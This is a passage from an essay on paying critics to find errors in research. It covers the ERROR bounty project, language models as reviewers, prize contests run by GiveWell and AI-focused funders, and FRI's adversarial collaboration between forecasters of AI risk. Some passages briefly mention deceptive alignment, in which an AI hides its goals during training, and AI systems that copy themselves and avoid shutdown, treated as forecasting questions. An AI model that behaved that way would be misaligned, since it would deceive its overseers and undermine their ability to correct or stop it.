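Elson's letter reported four completed reviews, one of which found a major error. With so few reviews, the true rate of major errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80%, and that range doesn't account for any bias in who agreed to take part.

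The project's other goal is to find out whether paying for error checks is worth the money. At the planned 2,500 francs per paper, if one paper in four has a major error, finding each one costs 10,000 francs on average. A grant that builds on a false result can easily waste more. Elson and colleagues would count such grants, and the better ideas the money could have funded, among the costs of leaving errors uncorrected. But error checks save this money only if other researchers notice the corrections, and Reinhart and Rogoff's famous number stayed in use for a while after critics refuted it.

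### Too few reviewers

To reach 100 papers in four years, the team needed to publish a review about every two weeks. In August 2024, Hussey expected three more the following month, which would have brought the total to four. The total was still four when Elson wrote to Gelman almost a year later. Unanswered requests to authors held the project back, as did the difficulty of finding suitable reviewers.

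Hussey told Nature in 2024 that finding reviewers is difficult because they need the right technical skills and no ties to the authors. They may also need to know the methods better than the authors do, so that they know which kinds of mistake are likely. Those who qualify are often doctoral students or postdocs, who might one day apply for a job or grant that the paper's author will help to decide. The project's reviews aren't secret, so criticizing a paper could hurt their careers, a risk that hackers who report software flaws rarely face.

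The payments don't solve the shortage of reviewers. Wessel suggested that $1,000 would tempt a postdoc earning $58,000 a year, for whom it is a little under a week's pay. It would tempt a senior professor much less, though the professor has less to lose by making enemies. Hussey has tried to train more reviewers through a master's course on error detection, which he started in 2023.

Poldrack thought journals would have too few reviewers to run such checks before publication unless scientists submitted about a tenth as many papers. The Unjournal, which aims to pay its evaluators about $450 on average, draws on some of the same people. One of its supporters suggested in a comment on Gelman's post that evaluators who find an error could also report it to ERROR and be paid again.

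### Several critics before publication

In 2020, the organisers of the Red Team Challenge paid several critics to attack a single unpublished study. The authors could still change the study, so critics could usefully object to its design. ERROR's papers are already published and much cited, so it is too late to change the design of a flawed experiment.

Several critics also make it possible to estimate how many problems everyone has missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If one critic finds a problems, another finds b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is

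N = a × b ÷ c

Suppose the first critic finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both critics will spot the easy problems and miss the subtle ones. A project with one reviewer per paper can't make this estimate unless the author rechecks everything, as Wessel did.

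The cheapest way to check an analysis may be to have a colleague redo it. In a 2018 post on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, a psychologist offered up to €760 for errors in his own work. He noted that the only one of his papers he hadn't had to correct was also the only one whose central analyses a co-author had independently redone, though he said this might be a coincidence.

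### Whether language models can fill the gap

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could serve as reviewers with no careers to protect. Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that a well-written paper already works as a detailed set of instructions for such a system. Given the paper and its data, a model can write code from the methods, rebuild the figures and compare its numbers with the published ones. Pielke, who has used these tools in his own research, says the cost of checking published work has collapsed, but he still thinks an expert has to judge the result.

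His main example is an audit of 138 papers written by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for estimating the income and wealth of the richest Americans. One or more anonymous auditors used AI tools to look for problems, and the economist Tyler Cowen publicised the results. The audit listed 147 serious problems, classing 53 as major defects and 94 as contested choices. It concluded that the direction of the main results generally survives but that "headline magnitudes often do not".

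The auditor published the 147 findings without the code or data behind them, so readers can't tell how many are real without redoing the audit. Readers also don't know who paid for it or whether the auditor left out findings that favoured the economists. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before a vote on a Californian tax on billionaires, a policy his research supports. The timing suggests a motive, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

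Such a system can be judged by its hit rate, the share of real errors it finds, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound papers it wrongly flags. Suppose it has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and it reads 100 papers, of which 25 have a major error. It will flag 20 faulty papers and 15 sound ones, so experts have to examine 35 papers instead of 100, but 5 faulty papers are missed. If only 5 of the 100 papers are faulty, the same system will flag 4 of them along with 19 sound ones, and experts will spend most of their time checking sound papers. ERROR's reviews could help measure both rates, since each records what an expert found in a particular paper, but four reviews are far too few.

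The Unjournal is running a different test. For *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro papers that its human evaluators had already assessed and asked for ratings on the same criteria. This can show whether the model's ratings resemble an expert's. It is less useful for checking whether the model finds real errors, because the human reviews don't list every error. Philip Trammell found five mistakes in the chapter on AI and growth that its authors had missed. If he hadn't, a language model that reported them would have seemed to be inventing them. The Unjournal also publishes its evaluations, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

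Rebuilding has a similar weakness, because a language model that saw the author's code in training might reproduce a bug from memory while appearing to work from the text. Pielke suggests using AI tools to check a rebuild made by other AI tools. That will catch some mistakes, but two copies of the same system may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

The more immediate problem for bounties is the volume of submissions. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid readers for errors they find in his books. Newsroom America, a small news site, carried a report that he had temporarily stopped accepting submissions because readers with language models were sending them faster than he could check them. The report is thinly sourced, but the same thing could plausibly happen to any bounty that pays per error. When finding a possible error takes almost no effort, the shortage is of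 people who can confirm errors, and they are mostly the same experts that ERROR has trouble recruiting.

### Paying for a judgement

Researchers who offer bounties on their own papers usually restrict them to indisputable errors. Alexander Max Bauer's rules, borrowed from the psychologists Gilad Feldman and Stuart Ritchie, require "objective errors" and exclude matters of opinion or interpretation. This protects authors from endless arguments and critics from being refused payment.

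Such a bounty would also exclude most of what matters in a long-range forecast. If Tom Davidson had offered one on his report about explosive growth, it would have paid a reader for finding the harmless sign error in the appendix, but not Benjamin Jones for his objection about bottlenecks, because we won't know for decades whether he is right.

The bounty would therefore pay people to look for the errors that matter least. A critic with a week to spare would earn more by checking units than by questioning a growth rate. Readers might then see a long list of corrected slips and assume that someone had examined the forecast thoroughly, even though nobody had been paid to examine the growth rate.

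ERROR's rules are broader, since they cover analyses that don't support a paper's conclusions, and the Hehman review shows that a critic can earn money by attacking a modelling choice. The reviewer only had to show that a claim in the paper failed when tested on the paper's own data, not that the choice was wrong in general. Some judgements in a forecast can be challenged in the same way. Titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards and got a past that its authors didn't believe in, which shows that the approach can work even though no one can observe the future. A bounty could pay critics for finding contradictions between a model and its author's other beliefs, or between a model and the historical record it is supposed to fit.

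That still leaves assumptions that fit everything known so far, such as a doubling time of 2 years when 3 would fit equally well. No test can currently tell which is right, so payment can only depend on whether someone, such as the forecaster or a panel of judges, finds the critic's argument convincing. The sponsor would then be paying critics for being persuasive, as several funders have done with prizes for essays that changed their minds.

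## Prizes for changing a funder's mind: GiveWell, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

In a prize contest, a sponsor publishes a conclusion and pays the people who argue most convincingly that it should change. Someone claiming an error bounty can demonstrate the error, but a contest entrant has to persuade the judges and can lose with a correct argument. Three funders ran contests like this in 2022 and 2023. GiveWell asked for criticism of its estimates of how much good charities do, while the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy asked for criticism of their forecasts about AI. All three used their own staff as judges, though the Future Fund also planned a second panel of outsiders.

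### GiveWell's contest

GiveWell recommends charities to donors. For each one it builds a spreadsheet that estimates how much good further donations would do. For a health charity, the main calculation is

good per dollar = burden of the disease × share of it that the programme prevents ÷ cost

GiveWell then divides the result by the good done by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. A score of 10 means a charity does ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, and in 2022 GiveWell looked for a score of roughly 10.

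In September 2022, GiveWell (2022) offered $20,000 for the best critique of one of these estimates, $10,000 for the runner-up, $5,000 for an honourable mention and $500 each for up to 50 other entries that met the rules. A critique had to imply a change of at least 10% in an existing estimate. GiveWell excluded proposals for new charities, arguments based only on intuition, and suggestions that would only make the spreadsheets easier to read.

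Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by how satisfied people say they are with their lives, thought the contest's scope was too narrow. He wrote in response to *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest* (Arjmand, 2022) that GiveWell seemed to want people to "check your working" rather than change its mind. His group's finding that therapy for depression does about nine times as much good as cash would not have qualified. Arjmand, who works for GiveWell, replied that GiveWell wanted critiques that were "relatively straightforward for us to evaluate".

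Two GiveWell employees judged the contest. According to its terms, one had overseen the estimates for GiveWell's top charities, and the other built and reviewed such estimates. The largest share of the score, 30%, depended on how likely a critique was to affect GiveWell's funding decisions. The terms also barred anything that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill of GiveWell", which is odd for a contest that pays for criticism. This was probably standard legal wording, since one prizewinner wrote that GiveWell's staff were fairly clearly not professional modellers.

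### What the winners changed

GiveWell received 49 eligible entries and liked them enough to award $99,500 instead of the $60,000 it had budgeted. It gave two first prizes, eight honourable mentions and 39 participation prizes. A researcher drew 100 separate suggestions from the entries and tracked what GiveWell would do about each.

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won a first prize for a critique of the estimate for Dispensers for Safe Water, which supplies chlorine for drinking water. They wanted GiveWell to include a trial it had left out, to discount future costs and benefits, and to replace its cap on the effect of chlorine with a formal calculation that weighs trial results against prior expectations. GiveWell still excluded the trial because it found the size of the effect implausible, but said it would consider the formal calculation. It admitted that it had overlooked an inconsistency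 in how it treated future deaths, and that one formula probably contained a minor error. It expected its estimate to change by "very roughly 5 to 10%". The rules had asked for critiques that implied a change of at least 10%, so one of the two best entries barely reached that size after GiveWell decided which parts to accept.

The other first prize went to Noah Haber, who criticized the way GiveWell ranks charities. A charity with a very uncertain estimate can reach the top by luck, the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau had described in railways and roads. Haber recommended running Monte Carlo simulations and ranking each charity by the 20th percentile of its results, the value it has an 80% chance of exceeding.

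GiveWell's example of bed nets in Uganda shows what this would do. Its best guess is that the nets do 18 times as much good as cash, but its 25th percentile is 7 times. The 20th percentile must be 7 or lower, so the nets would fall below a bar of 10 unless GiveWell lowered it for every program.

A year later, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell declined to adopt Haber's rule. It argued that it already adjusts doubtful inputs, so ranking charities by a low percentile as well would penalise them twice for the same doubt. For example, a study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their income as adults by 10% a year, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, or about 1.3%. GiveWell did agree to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for its main inputs, and found that some differences between countries in its bed net estimates probably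 came from noisy data on insecticide resistance. It didn't expect large changes in its grants. It also acknowledged that nobody will ever know whether its approach or Haber's is better, because that would require knowing the inputs' true values.

The largest change that GiveWell put a number on came from a critique written before the contest. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute were rebuilding GiveWell's estimate for deworming when they noticed that GiveWell had assumed the gain in income would last 40 years without shrinking, although the main study's data suggested a decline. They calculated that allowing for the decline would cut the estimate by 60% to 70%. GiveWell replied that if the gain shrinks over time, it should also start from a higher level, and both sides settled on a cut of 10% to 30%.

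An invented example shows how much the starting level matters. A gain of $10 a year for 40 years adds up to $400. If the gain shrinks by 5% a year, the total is about $174, or 56% less. If it starts at $18 and shrinks at the same rate, the total is about $314, which is 22% less than $400. GiveWell estimated that the critique would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of its funding, and gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 for inspiring the contest. The institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* lists twelve more objections it came across while replicating the spreadsheets.

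### A rebuilt spreadsheet

One of the eight honourable mentions went to Alex Bates, who posts online as froolow and models the cost-effectiveness of drugs for a pharmaceutical company. He described in *A critical review of GiveWell's 2022 cost-effectiveness model* how he went through GiveWell's spreadsheet cell by cell until he had too many possible improvements to track on paper. He found it quicker to build his own version from scratch. His contest entry compares the two, measured in multiples of GiveDirectly:

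| Charity | GiveWell's model | Bates's rebuild | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10.5 | 21.2 | +101% |
| GiveDirectly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Deworm the World | 16.6 | 10.8 | −35% |
| END Fund | 11.9 | 15.2 | +27% |
| SCI Foundation | 13.4 | 11.0 | −19% |
| Sightsavers | 26.7 | 32.3 | +20% |
| Malaria Consortium | 9.8 | 9.0 | −9% |
| Helen Keller International | 28.1 | 23.0 | −18% |

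The results changed by 28.8% on average, up or down, and Sightsavers overtook Helen Keller International as the best charity. Bates still called the agreement between the two versions a strong sign that the original model was reliable, apart from its result for the Against Malaria Foundation. He warned that his own version probably contained at least one major error. He had run out of time to include one charity, and he had copied GiveWell's adjustments for how its grants affect other donors' spending because they were outside his expertise.

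The doubling for the Against Malaria Foundation came from an apparent mistake. GiveWell assumed that for each malaria death the Malaria Consortium's drugs prevented, they also prevented half a death from other causes, but it made no such allowance for the foundation's bed nets. GiveWell explained that the drug trials measured cases of malaria, so it had to add the other deaths. The bed net trials measured deaths from all causes, so adding half a death would have counted some deaths twice. Bates had suspected that he was double counting, and accepted the correction.

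The two sides didn't settle a second disagreement. GiveWell divided a cash transfer among the 4.7 people in an average household, but for deworming it multiplied one person's extra income by 2 to reflect sharing. Bates thought this was inconsistent and used the cash method for both. GiveWell replied that the difference was deliberate, because a household with two earners gains proportionally less when one of them gets a raise. Bates agreed that each method was reasonable on its own but still thought using both favoured GiveDirectly.

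GiveWell conceded one arithmetic error. If 10% of a donation may be stolen and 5% of the monitoring may be false, it subtracted 15%. The correct figure is 14.5%, because the 5% applies only to the remaining 90%. GiveWell thought fixing this kind of error might change some estimates by around 5%, which would rarely affect a grant, and didn't make it a priority.

Most of the 28.8% therefore came from choices GiveWell defended, and from Bates misreading at least one of them. The rebuild also showed how hard the original was to follow. GiveWell acknowledged that several entrants had proposed things it already did, because a calculation was in another spreadsheet or a parameter had an unclear name. Some of its inputs weren't public.

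### The Future Fund's published odds

The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI was one of its main priorities. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, September 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for a single essay. It listed three probabilities and the changes to them that would earn the largest prizes. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a world in which computer programs can do any job a person can, for $25 an hour or less, or an equally profound transformation.

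| Question | Published probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund and described them as betting odds he considered fair. He gave about a page of reasons for them, and there was no model to rebuild. Smaller prizes included $200,000 for an essay the fund considered the standard reference on a question or the standard critique of its position, and at least $50,000 each for the three most informative essays.

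The thresholds look symmetrical but demand very different amounts of evidence. Under Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. Raising it to 75%, which is odds of 3, takes evidence of strength 17. Lowering it to 3% takes evidence about 6 times as likely if the claim were false. On the question of catastrophe, then, a sceptic could win $1.5 million with much weaker evidence than a pessimist would need.

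Beckstead and his colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI could admit that the spending was a mistake. Their remedy was a panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment and independent of the fund. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with a limit of one entrant per question.

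### What entrants objected to

Beckstead asked readers why the contest might fail. Several replied that they didn't know which of his beliefs his probabilities depended on. One worried that people would attack arguments the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would then take its unclaimed $1.5 million as evidence that it was right.

In comments on Beckstead's announcement, others objected to the limits on what could win. Someone who persuaded the fund that money can't do much about the danger, or that another cause is more important, would have changed its spending without moving any of the three probabilities. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could judge cleanly.

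The thresholds also drew criticism, because two essays that each moved Beckstead halfway to one might both earn nothing, or the second might earn the whole prize. One reader suggested paying in proportion to how far each essay shifted the odds. Another replied that this would overpay for small shifts, because a shift a tenth as large affects perhaps a tenth as many decisions and improves each by a tenth as much, so it has about a hundredth of the value. On that reasoning the thresholds made sense, though they were still hard on entrants.

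The fund didn't promise to read every entry, and said it would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones. The superforecasters would also see only a selection of popular or nominated entries. Readers objected that the forums where most entries appeared attract people who already worry about AI. One said that about half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had received almost no attention online, and that the judges found them only because the judges had read every entry.

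In November 2022, before the deadline, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned, so the panel was never tested. Beckstead wrote that it was "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out" and suggested that people save their essays for a contest Open Philanthropy was planning. Some had already published theirs, including Katja Grace, whose "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" is listed on the Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page. Under the rules, entrants had agreed not to hold FTX's charitable arm liable for any damages connected with the contest.

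### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. It kept two of the Future Fund's questions, on whether AGI will arrive by 2043 and on the chance of catastrophe if it arrives by 2070, and dropped the thresholds. An entry could win by changing a judge's central estimate, by changing how the judge's uncertainty was spread, or by clarifying what research was needed. Changes in the judges' beliefs accounted for 67% of the score, and clarifying concepts for 33%. The rules also addressed a complaint about the earlier contest by sending every good-faith entry to the judges.

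The judges were Open Philanthropy employees. The funder kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't write to suit one judge's beliefs. Some of the judges worked on global health, not AI. Open Philanthropy published only the range of their probabilities, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. Entrants could also read the reports by Davidson, Carlsmith and others, which Open Philanthropy said broadly reflected the panel's views.

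It received 135 entries, and Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the six winners:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow (first prize) argued that financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years. If investors expected either enormous wealth or extinction, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher.
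- Quintin Pope (first prize) argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow its good behaviour.
- David Wheaton (second prize) put the probability of "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system behaves well in training to hide other goals, below 1% by default.
- Zach Freitas-Groff (second prize) estimated starting probabilities of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events.
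- Michael Cohen (third prize) argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.
- Alex Bates (third prize), who had rebuilt GiveWell's model, applied uncertainty analysis to forecasts of AI risk.

None of the titles suggests that AI is more dangerous or will arrive sooner than the judges thought, and at least five suggest that it is less dangerous or will arrive later. This is roughly what you would expect if the judges were willing to reward arguments against their employer's views.

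The announcement doesn't report whether those views changed or give a figure for any judge's change of opinion, although the judges were scoring entries mainly on how far they changed the judges' minds. Open Philanthropy had published its judges' probabilities before the contest and could easily have published them again afterwards. Schukraft wrote that the judges didn't endorse every argument, and that they sometimes liked an entry for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He added that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners.

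Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for what it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI, which wasn't a contest entry. This was a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. As with GiveWell and deworming, the criticism the sponsor valued most came from people already working on the problem.

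### Whether a sponsor can judge an attack on its own premises

One good reason for a sponsor to judge its own contest is that it wants to know whether to spend its money differently, and outsiders can't tell it which arguments its staff find convincing. Beckstead and his colleagues gave this reason for judging the Future Fund's contest themselves.

The choice of winners gives little sign of bias, but the prizes are small compared with the funding that a change of mind could redirect. GiveWell gave Haber $20,000 and kept the ranking method he had criticized. The Future Fund said that a real change in its beliefs about AI would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. A sponsor could pay its critics generously for years without redirecting any of its funding, so the prizes alone are weak evidence that it has listened.

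Sponsors probably protect their premises more through contest rules than through judging. GiveWell's rules excluded Plant's argument about how to measure wellbeing, and the Future Fund's rules excluded the argument that spending can't reduce the danger. Both sponsors had a practical reason for the limits, since broad arguments are hard to compare, but the limits kept out some of the arguments that would have changed their spending most.

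Outside judges would solve only part of this. The Future Fund's panel could have awarded money to an entrant the fund had passed over, but could not have made the fund change its grants. The superforecasters would also have had their own opinions. The rules suggested they might reward an entry that shifted their probabilities far enough, and the superforecasters who later read Carlsmith's report put the risk lower than he did. An essay arguing that the risk is small might move Beckstead a long way from 15%, but it can't move someone far who already thinks the risk is 1%. Replacing the sponsor with outside judges therefore changes which arguments are likely to win, and might even put the sponsor's harshest critics at a disadvantage.

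GiveWell has since tried questions that measurements will settle, without anyone having to be persuaded. In *Forecast with GiveWell*, hosted by the forecasting website Metaculus, it asked the public whether a water programme in two Indian states would reach certain targets, such as 65% of the households served having chlorinated water in its first two years. GiveWell's researchers still chose the winners of the prizes for the best comments, partly by how much a comment could influence GiveWell's confidence in its own forecasts.

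## Adversarial collaboration between opposing forecasters of AI risk

GiveWell could let measurements settle its water forecasts because the results would arrive within a few years. Waiting for the outcome isn't practical for people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so in an adversarial collaboration they try to agree on what earlier evidence should change whose mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which had run the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, tried this with 22 forecasters in 2023.

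### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used it on a dispute about how people answer a probability puzzle. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most then judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fits a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some people read "and" the way they would in "we invited friends and colleagues", which includes friends who aren't colleagues and colleagues who aren't friends.

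Hertwig and Kahneman settled on the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which Hertwig considered unambiguous. Hertwig expected people to stop making the mistake of estimating more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, and Kahneman expected the mistake to remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. In the first experiment, one group of students estimated that 25 out of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and another group estimated that 40 were feminist bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed removing an unrelated question that the students had answered alongside each estimate. The averages fell to 21 and 22, as he had predicted. Kahneman proposed adding five unrelated questions, and the mistake came back, with averages of 14 and 23.

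Nobody had expected the unrelated questions to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes don't rely on the stereotype, but they still disagreed about the explanation. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues again found the mistake in the Linda problem, and found no support for Hertwig's original explanation (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*).

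The 2001 paper includes rules based partly on what had gone wrong. The two sides agree on a test and say in advance which results would change their minds. An arbiter whom both trust records the predictions, controls the data and settles disagreements. Each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the first results. Everyone signs a joint article, and if one side withdraws, the arbiter may publish with the other. The journal soon printed an *Erratum* (2001) because Edwin Locke had pointed out that he and two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, had already done something similar.

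### Twenty-two forecasters

Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the 2022 tournament, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI, so FRI ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes that study.

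FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed FRI or other participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. FRI expected them to estimate a chance above 10% of an existential catastrophe, which it defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended the first candidates for the concerned group. FRI looked for people on both sides who would be good at discussing their views with opponents.

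The study lasted eight weeks. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some did extra work unpaid. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which each summarised the other's view. FRI also gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with experts who worked on it. The concerned participants had no equivalent reading or sessions on scepticism, so the study was a better test of whether the sceptics were uninformed than of whether the concerned participants were.

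| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but argument seems to have caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, just before the study began. One had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

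In a survey at the end, members of each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the remaining gap. The definition of catastrophe explains only part of it. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

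### How much the best crux could settle

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. Participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI worked out the chance of catastrophe after a "no" from

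P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

The best question for bringing opponents together was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The group medians were:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 25% | 1% |
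| Chance of catastrophe if no | 22.8% | 0.1% |

Putting these into the formula gives 23.3% for the concerned group and 0.11% for the sceptics, a gap of 23.2 points. After a no, the gap would be 22.7 points. After a yes, it would be 24 points, because the concerned group would also become more worried. These medians come from different people, so they give only a rough picture. FRI also did the calculation for each pair of opponents. For the middle pair in its ranking, the expected gap fell by 1.22 points (about 5%), from 22.7 to 21.48. If every further crux closed the same share of the remaining gap, it would take about 13 cruxes to halve the disagreement.

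Percentage points understate how much a yes would change the sceptics' estimate. It would multiply that estimate by ten and cut the ratio between the two groups' estimates from more than 200 to 25. But the sceptics gave a yes only a 1% chance. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved, the concerned participants' median estimate would drop to 6%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics' estimate would move to 1% if the median superforecaster's reached 5%. FRI thinks the more likely explanation is that people expect their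 peers to change their minds only because of important new information, though deference to the group could produce the same answers.

For the median participant in either group, six questions had no value for settling the argument about extinction. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

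The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They still disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Such outcomes include the loss of half the population or a steep fall in well-being as well as existential catastrophe, so some of the agreement comes from the broader question. Even so, a reader who saw only the sceptics' 0.12% would greatly underestimate how dangerous they think AI is.

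### What happened to the short-term forecasts

Most of the study's questions run until 2030, so it is too early to score them as a set, but the 2022 tournament had some that ended earlier. Its superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected this in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

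This was a clear miss, but by the sceptics' own estimates it was not a reason to worry much more about extinction. In the 2023 study, their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether or not AI reached the study's coding milestone by 2030. It was 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not. The sceptics had also thought the mathematical milestone was more likely than the concerned group did, giving it a 20% chance compared with the concerned group's 10%.

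A concerned forecaster could reply that people who underestimated AI this badly over three years should be less confident about the next 75. That is a reasonable point, but FRI's questions weren't designed to capture it, because FRI asked participants what each event would imply about AI and not how far a run of bad forecasts should lower their trust in their own judgement.

### The joint statement of 2025

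Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop in July 2025. Participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Arvind Narayanan. They looked for short-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, drafted a statement, and the two sides revised it until both accepted it. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared that November on the blog of the magazine Asterisk.

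Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expected AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and both thought that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that:

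- strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029;
- nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI systems with human values;
- AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons;
- independent auditors should regularly examine the most advanced systems;
- rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous.

The AI 2027 forecasters barely agreed with the first of these. Their median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, and they expected progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, more likely than not within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan thought strong AGI would need a long period of learning from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress, and they expected humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides also disagreed about how well benchmark scores predict usefulness at work, and whether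 other safeguards would hold if developers failed to align an AI system much more capable than humans.

The agreement about what strong AGI would mean is close to true by definition, since a machine that can do everything people do would change the world. It is still useful because it narrows the dispute over whether AI is "normal" to whether anyone can build such a machine soon. But Kapoor and colleagues gave probabilities or dates for only one side, so nobody can calculate the gap as FRI did. They also didn't say what evidence would change either side's mind, which Kahneman's rules require. A reader asked them for this in the comments. They wrote that they were working together on measures that would show early on which future was arriving.

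### One model, two sets of inputs

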